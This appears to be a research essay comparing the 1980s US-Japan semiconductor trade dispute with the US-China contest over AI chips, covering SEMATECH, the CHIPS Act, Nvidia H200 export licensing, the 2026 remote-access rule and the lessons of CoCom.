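The proposed agreement would cover intellectual property, energy supply, the movement of engineers, reviews of foreign investment and the enforcement of export controls. It would not set price floors, because Taiwanese factories mostly make chips for American companies instead of competing with them.

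But Japan signed under threat despite formal talks, and the proposal concedes that the 1986 terms were "hardly reciprocal". Taiwan would start from a weaker position, since it has no formal diplomatic relations with Washington and wants American security assurances. A written agreement might still help by making American demands public. Japan's experience with the secret letter on market share is a good reason to make them public.

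### "Chip War" and the change of product

Chris Miller, a historian at Tufts University, gives companies more of the credit for the American recovery. His *Chip War* (2022), the best-known history of the industry, traces part of it to IBM's first personal computer, which used a processor bought from Intel and software bought from Microsoft. In the mid-1980s Andy Grove took Intel out of DRAMs, the product it had built its business on, to concentrate on processors.

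The move succeeded because a processor, unlike a DRAM chip, is hard to replace. If a computer maker switched to an incompatible processor, its customers' programs would stop working. Hart and Kim call the resulting system "Wintelism", after Microsoft's Windows and Intel. The firms that controlled the technical standards dominated those that assembled the computers, including IBM. Intel's stock market value rose by 4,500 percent under Grove, according to a timeline drawn from Miller's book.

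Miller also gives a large role to Micron, which stayed in DRAMs with money from Jack Simplot, a potato billionaire. Micron learned to make memory cheaply, and in 1995 it shocked Japanese producers by selling older DRAMs for far less than they did. Silicon Valley companies were also happy to help Korean firms undercut Japan. Miller recounts that Jerry Sanders, the head of AMD, explained that "my enemy's enemy is my friend". Miller thinks Japan's lead was unsustainable anyway, because cheap capital had encouraged its chipmakers to pursue output and neglect profit.

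Kenneth Flamm, the economist who studied the 1986 agreement, finds Miller's account of Micron implausible. In a 2024 review of *Chip War*, he points out that processors and other non-memory chips made up most of the growth in American chip sales in the 1990s. This supports what Miller says about Intel but weakens what he says about Micron. Micron also did not rely on cost cutting alone. It kept using trade law, winning duties on Taiwanese chips in 1997 after its earlier complaints against Japanese and Korean firms.

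The switch from memory chips to processors best explains the American recovery, but it is hard to turn into advice. Intel already had a processor business when it gave up memory, and it was lucky that IBM had chosen its chip. American firms today already make the most valuable AI chips, so they have no obvious better product to move to. In this respect, their position is closer to that of Japanese firms in 1986 than to Intel's.

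Miller himself does not conclude that Washington should leave competition with China to companies. In an interview for The Diplomat's *Chip War* (2022), he said that both governments see chips as crucial to their rivalry. China worries about its dependence on imports from Taiwan, Japan and the United States, while Washington worries that Chinese chipmaking could erode its military advantage. Japan was an American ally, and its chips never posed that kind of threat.

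A commentary called *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war* compares Miller's "Chip War" with Fred Warshofsky's 1989 book of the same name, about the challenge from Japan. The commentary, for the Japanese think tank Institute of Geoeconomics, finds some of the same worries in both books but treats China's military aims as the important difference.

Since then Miller has concentrated on control of the supply chain. In December 2025 he warned that Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chip to China put national security and the American AI industry at risk. In November 2026 he wrote in The Straits Times' *The chip war's next battleground* that supply chains would be the main battleground, with each side looking for the other's weak points, from chipmaking tools to rare earths. Flamm notes that Miller thinks people overstate how far export controls held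 back the Soviet Union, yet calls them a potentially devastating weapon against China. Flamm says the reader is left wondering what changed.

### Carl Benedikt Frey's case for open competition

In *How America Outcompeted Japan*, a 2025 essay for Foreign Affairs, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that the United States won through competition and flexible supply chains, and that tariffs and government favour for particular companies had little to do with it.

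He gives competition law much of the credit. IBM had sold its software and computers together, which left little room for other companies' programs. Under antitrust pressure in 1968, it separated the two, and independent software companies such as Microsoft later grew in the market that opened up. The break-up of the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1984 removed another gatekeeper just as the internet was emerging. New companies could raise money on the stock market instead of selling themselves to a larger rival. American firms also bought parts from Taiwan and moved assembly to China, which eroded Japan's cost advantage.

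Japan's system was better at improving existing products. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Frey cites the economist Edwin Mansfield's finding that about two-thirds of Japanese research spending went on better production processes. American firms spent most of theirs on new products. Close ties among Japanese companies sped up small improvements but kept newcomers out, which became a handicap once software mattered more than hardware.

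Frey compares 2,271 antitrust cases that the American government brought over 42 years with six in Japan, but the Japanese figure covers only criminal prosecutions, which weakens the comparison. More seriously, his theory explains why Japan produced no Microsoft but not why it lost the DRAM market to South Korean firms. Those firms belonged to large conglomerates, much like Japan's own, and Bown and Wang note that Samsung and Hyundai received subsidised credit.

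Frey thinks China has Japan's weakness in a more severe form. China grew quickly while local governments competed for investment and tried out their own policies. Since then Beijing has taken back control, and officials can meet their innovation targets by filing worthless patents. Frey expects this to hold China back as it runs out of foreign technology to copy. Yet he also says China performs best in AI, electric vehicles and solar power, where its companies compete fiercely. If competition is what matters, AI is one of the industries where the United States should least expect China to fail as Japan did.

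Frey also worries that America is giving up its advantage. He criticises Trump for demanding 15 percent of the revenue from certain Nvidia and AMD sales to China, and for urging Intel's chief executive to resign. He wrote that the immediate test was whether the leading AI companies would go public and stay independent or fall under the control of a few technology giants. Anthropic met the first of those conditions when it went public in November 2026.

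### SEMATECH and public money for research

American chip companies have always relied on government support as well as markets. The military and space programmes bought about half of the country's integrated circuits in the early 1960s, and Intel started partly on a government-backed loan, according to Prestowitz. SEMATECH, the research consortium that fourteen American chipmakers formed in 1987, continued this tradition and borrowed ideas from Japan's joint research programme of the 1970s. The Defense Department gave it $100 million a year for five years from 1988, and the members paid a similar amount.

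Economists have two main arguments for such a consortium. The first is that research by one firm helps its rivals, so each firm spends less than would be best for the industry as a whole. A consortium can make its members spend more. The second is that firms waste money by doing the same research separately, which a consortium can help them avoid.

SEMATECH originally planned to develop manufacturing methods that all its members could use. But the members competed with one another, and few wanted to share their best methods. The consortium soon shifted its money towards American suppliers of chipmaking equipment, whose machines every member could buy. These suppliers needed customers, and in 1985 they had opposed the chipmakers' petition against Japan because Japanese orders were keeping them in business. One supplier, GCA, which made the machines that print circuits on silicon, failed in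 1993 despite SEMATECH's support.

Irwin and Peter Klenow tested the two arguments in a 1996 study by comparing research spending at member companies with spending at other American chip firms, before and after SEMATECH began. They estimated that membership reduced the members' combined research spending by about $300 million a year. This suggests that the consortium cut duplication rather than prompting companies to do more research. It also weakens the case for the subsidy, because if SEMATECH saved its members three times what the government paid, they had good reason to fund it themselves. The study measured only spending, so it could not show whether firms learned as much as before.

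In another 1996 study, Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan examined a sample of SEMATECH projects and found that members earned a good return. This fits the idea that sharing research saved money, but it is also a reason to let members pay for the research themselves.

Flamm thinks SEMATECH's greatest contribution came later, when it helped coordinate an industry-wide effort to bring out a new generation of manufacturing equipment every two years instead of every three. If each generation doubles the number of components that fit on a chip, a two-year cycle gives a 64-fold increase over twelve years, while a three-year cycle gives a 16-fold increase. Flamm notes that chip innovation sped up after 1994 and that prices fell at unprecedented rates. The timing is consistent with his view, but American firms were also gaining from the boom in processors, and better machines would help any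 chipmaker that could buy them, including Korean ones. Bown and Wang describe the reviews of SEMATECH as mixed.

### The CHIPS Act

The CHIPS Act of 2022 committed more than $50 billion over five years, compared with $500 million for the SEMATECH consortium. Even after inflation, that is over forty times as much. About $39 billion was for factories and $11 billion for research. A leading-edge factory now costs around $20 billion, so the factory money would fully fund only about two. The government instead used it to cover part of the cost of many projects.

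SEMATECH was meant to help American companies catch up with Japanese ones, whereas the CHIPS Act mainly aims to get factories built in the United States, whoever owns them. TSMC and Samsung both won large grants. The American share of world chip manufacturing fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent by 2023, and the 2021 chip shortage cost the American economy about $240 billion, according to Campanella (2023). SEMATECH's record is therefore weak evidence of whether the CHIPS Act will work, because a research consortium can succeed without any new factories, and a subsidised factory can make the country less vulnerable to a blockade of Taiwan even if no American company becomes more competitive.

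TSMC's history is a better precedent. Taiwan's government put about $100 million towards the company's first factory, as much as SEMATECH received in a single year, and supplied 48 percent of its starting capital. Prestowitz cites TSMC as proof that industrial policy works. But Taiwan was funding an unusually good idea, and governments have spent plenty on worse ones. Japan spent $400 million on its "Fifth Generation" computer project, which aimed at advances in AI, and closed it after ten years, having produced software that hardly anyone wanted.

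By early 2025 the factory programme appeared to be working. Campanella and Haigh (2025) cite a Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that planned investments would give the United States almost 30 percent of world capacity for chips below ten nanometres by 2032, compared with 2 percent for China. The association's members receive the subsidies, and the forecast counts factories that companies had not yet finished.

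In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's unpaid CHIPS Act grants and money from a related defence programme into a government stake of about 10 percent in the company. That month the Commerce Department also moved to take back $7.4 billion from Natcast, the non-profit that was to run the law's main research centre. The centre was the part of the law that most resembled SEMATECH.

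## How does the AI chip contest differ, and is CoCom a closer parallel?

In the 1980s Washington wanted Japanese memory chips to cost more and American chips to sell better in Japan. Now it wants to keep China short of AI chips, mainly through export controls, which ban the sale of a technology abroad or require a licence for it. CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc, had a similar purpose. But China is far more central to world trade than the Soviet Union was.

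### Security and aims

Japan relied on American military protection throughout the chip dispute, whereas China is the United States' main military rival. Explaining the purpose of the new export controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said they could, over time, "degrade" the "battlefield capabilities" of America's adversaries (quoted in Lind and Mastanduno, *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Texas National Security Review, 2025).

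This difference affects how each dispute can end. Japan could meet most American demands by making fewer chips and buying more foreign ones, and it still had the world's largest memory industry afterwards. China has no similar concession to offer, because Washington objects to the capability itself.

Some of the old methods have returned, though. In 2017 the Trump administration opened a case against China under section 301, the law that American chipmakers had used against Japan, and in 2018 it put 25 percent tariffs on Chinese chips. In the "Phase One" agreement of February 2020, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years, including chips and chipmaking tools. Bown likens this promise to the 1986 agreement. He also notes that the administration was restricting sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms group, and would soon restrict sales to SMIC,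 China's leading contract chipmaker. Both were natural customers for those products. China did buy chips and tools faster than other goods on the list, but probably because its companies were stockpiling before the next controls.

Washington has also used its export controls to bargain with China. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in late May it told suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China. By August it had reversed both decisions, reportedly because China had agreed to relax its own controls on critical minerals. That looks more like a trade negotiation than an attempt to deny China a military technology.

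### Which country was ahead

Japan made about three-quarters of the world's DRAM memory chips in 1986, so the United States was putting pressure on the market leader, whereas China trails in AI chips. By 2025 SMIC could make 5-nanometre chips, but Taiwan's TSMC was making more advanced 3-nanometre ones, and a larger share of SMIC's chips were faulty. Nvidia's chips still dominated the training of the most advanced AI models in July 2026, according to Li (2026) in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

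China today may be better compared with Japan a decade before the 1986 agreement. Japan had less than 30 percent of the DRAM market in 1978 and caught up by investing through slumps. The comparison is reasonable for investment, but Japanese chipmakers could buy American machinery while they were catching up, whereas China's can't buy the best tools.

### The chip industry and the size of the market

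American chipmakers led the fight with Japan but resisted the one with China, mainly because their customers had moved. Bown's figures show how the main markets' shares of world chip imports changed:

| Importer | 1995 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 percent | 5 percent |
| European Union | 15 percent | 6 percent |
| Japan | 8 percent | 3 percent |
| China | 1 percent | 23 percent |

A tariff hurts a foreign chipmaker only if the company needs the American market, and by 2019 few did. American chip companies earned more than a third of their revenue from sales to companies in China. Many also designed chips at home and had them made in Taiwan, so a tariff could hit their own products.

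American companies also had power through their supply of design software and machinery, but Washington was slow to recognise it. In 2019 it stopped American firms from selling chips to Huawei without a licence. Only 5 percent of China's chip imports came from the United States, however, and Huawei bought from Taiwan and South Korea instead. In 2020 the Commerce Department extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made with American tools, which forced TSMC and Samsung to choose between Huawei and their American suppliers. The choice was easy because three American companies sold about 85 percent of the world's chip-design software, and three Californian firms sold over 40 percent of its chipmaking equipment.

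The industry was also divided in the 1980s. IBM wanted cheap memory, and the toolmakers opposed the chipmakers' petition. Companies in both periods followed their commercial interests, which may change again if Chinese AI chips start taking Nvidia's customers outside China. For now, Nvidia has to adapt to policy more than it shapes it. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said in November 2026 that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

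### China's power to retaliate

Japan never retaliated seriously against the 1987 tariffs, but China has repeatedly responded to American controls by restricting exports of minerals such as gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. It supplies most of the world's stock of these four. It has also warned South Korea not to send equipment containing Chinese rare earths to American military contractors. Its regulators can block mergers between foreign companies, as they did in 2018 by refusing to approve the American chip designer Qualcomm's purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP.

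Japan had some leverage in the 1980s because American computer makers depended on its DRAMs. The 1988 shortage hurt them badly, but the Japanese government did not use this dependence as a threat.

China has used its leverage selectively. It answered the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 with tariffs on nearly $100 billion of goods, but left out integrated circuits and chipmaking equipment because its factories needed them.

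Such leverage can also fade once a country uses it. In July 2019 Japan threatened to restrict three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, in a dispute that went back to the Second World War. Japan supplied over 90 percent of South Korea's imports of two of them. It never cut off the supply, but by 2020 a South Korean company was reportedly making its own etching gas and preparing to produce another of the chemicals. The leverage China gets from minerals and America gets from chipmaking tools could weaken in the same way, though a lithography machine, which prints circuits on silicon, is much harder to replace than a gas.

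### American controls in December 2026

The current controls date from October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make advanced chips. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips for China, and in October 2023 the government changed its performance limits to cover them. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

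President Trump then allowed some sales. After a 2025 meeting with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, he said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a powerful chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation. Since January 2026 officials have considered applications one by one. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff before they go on to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

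Beijing then kept most of the chips out. In July an American official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August China began admitting small numbers case by case. Reportedly, each buyer could have up to 100,000 under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong.

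Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping. Those sales cannot account for all the chips in Hong Kong, because the chips would then have sold for about $4,000 each, far less than an H200 costs.

As these sales stopped, Washington tightened the rules on renting. A Chinese company that can't import an AI chip can rent one over the internet, for example in a Malaysian data centre. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule restricting this, which took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues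 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same applies to customers from other countries under an American arms embargo.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one. Those already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

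The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) links the rule's timing to the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Treasury secretary had accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly against the company, and Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The announcement by BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

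### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

The 1986 agreement helped Samsung because Japanese supply tightened just as the company was ready to sell DRAMs. Export controls could help Huawei and other Chinese designers of AI chips in the same way, by removing their strongest competitor from a growing market.

Li reports that Chinese companies had passed half of China's AI chip market by July 2026. Huawei's Eric Xu says that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) ("Head of Huawei"), though Huawei admits that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect the Chinese share to grow much further.

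These figures are a poor measure of how many chips China makes, because Chinese companies' share also rises when Nvidia sells less. If Chinese firms sell 40 chips and foreign firms sell 60, and foreign sales then fall to 30, the Chinese share rises from 40 to 57 percent with no increase in Chinese sales. Production does seem to be the main limit. In September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but conceded that it could not meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

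The comparison with South Korea is weaker here. Samsung had a licence for Micron's technology, and nobody stopped it from buying machinery. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and export controls prevent Chinese chipmakers from buying them. The controls bring these chipmakers customers but also make it harder for them to produce enough chips.

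The American controls probably gave Chinese chip suppliers their opening, and Beijing now protects those suppliers too. In 2020 Bown asked whether Washington might do better to keep China dependent on American chips while withholding the tools to make its own. The H200 licences came close to trying this, but China turned most of the chips away. By 2026, lifting the controls was not enough to bring Nvidia back.

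Lind and Mastanduno suggest that the scarcity of chips may even be speeding up Chinese innovation. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model approached the best American ones in January 2025 after training on fewer and weaker chips. DeepSeek's success shows that the controls did not stop Chinese progress, but the company might have done at least as well with better chips. They also quote an expert's estimate that a Chinese firm could need 3,000 of Nvidia's weaker H800 chips for a job that takes an American firm 1,000 H100s.

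### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began in 1949. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. It had no treaty because some governments did not want to advertise that they were discriminating against the Soviet bloc. Delegates met in Paris to agree on lists of technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines. A related body applied similar controls to China.

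A member could ask the others for an exception to sell a listed item by showing that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to use it militarily. During the thaw in relations with Moscow in the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions each year. CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each member decide what to export and includes Russia, so it is of little use against China.

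Nobody knows how much CoCom slowed the Soviet Union. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export control work, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of 2–5 years. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet theft and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and both came from people with an interest in strong controls.

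### Three lessons from CoCom

Lind and Mastanduno's first lesson is that controls expand. In 1976 an official American study, the Bucy Report, argued that design and manufacturing knowledge mattered more than finished products, a view that made it harder to separate civilian from military goods. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington pressed its allies to restrict even ordinary personal computers. Sullivan promised that the controls on China would be a "high fence" around a "small yard", but the US has widened them several times since.

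The controls have grown, but the H200 licences loosened them, and the November 2026 rule also formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden plan for licensing AI chips worldwide. CoCom's exceptions similarly mixed loosening and tightening.

The second lesson is that the target gets much of the technology anyway. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB officers were trying to steal Western technology, including some 60 at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. The Soviet Union then struggled to use what it obtained. Installing a new process put factory managers' output quotas at risk. Some managers were so unsure of imported equipment that they made the British suppliers of a chemical plant rewrite "open valve A" to specify using both hands and making three turns anticlockwise.

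China has evaded controls through smuggling, shell companies and rented computing. Its firms are also much better than Soviet industry was at turning foreign technology into products, as their success in solar panels and batteries suggests. But smuggling may matter less for AI chips than it did for Soviet weapons. A stolen design or a few machines could improve a whole class of submarine, while an AI developer needs thousands of chips and has to replace them every few years. Journalists traced about $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips in 2025, less than half of what Nvidia legally sold to China in one quarter of 2026.

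The third lesson is that controls cause quarrels between allies. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, and European governments told the companies to ignore it. Trade with the Soviet bloc was then at most 10 percent of CoCom members' total trade. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so restricting sales to it costs them far more. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to limit its exports of chipmaking technology only "under significant duress".

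American companies can lose too if foreign customers redesign their products to avoid American parts. After the United States restricted satellite technology, American firms' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005.

### Toshiba–Kongsberg and Japan's controls of 2023

Japan was a CoCom member throughout its chip dispute with the United States. In 1987, the year of the American tariffs, US intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers. Investigators discovered that Toshiba Machine, part of one of Japan's largest DRAM makers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines in breach of CoCom rules. Toshiba had previously turned the Soviet buyers away, but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling them similar equipment.

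Washington used trade law against Japan's chipmakers in the same year that it treated Japan as a partner in export controls against Moscow. It now uses both trade law and export controls against China.

Japan is again a partner in American-led export controls, as it was under CoCom. In July 2023 it began requiring licences for exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment to most countries, including China. The rules do not name China, and Japan resisted when Washington wanted to extend controls to chipmaking chemicals. CoCom members adopted a common list at the same time, whereas each government now negotiates separately with Washington and writes its own rules. Chinese companies used the delay between the United States' controls and those of its partners to stockpile lithography machines.

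Two export control specialists, Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, have proposed a new CoCom to close such gaps. Lind and Mastanduno oppose the idea because a formal body would force countries to choose sides openly, and some, such as South Korea, might refuse to join. Their caution is understandable, but Toshiba broke the embargo when it saw competitors doing so, which is a reason to have common rules. Bills in the US Senate would instead compel Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. That could close the gap faster than negotiation, but it would risk another quarrel like the one over the Soviet pipeline.
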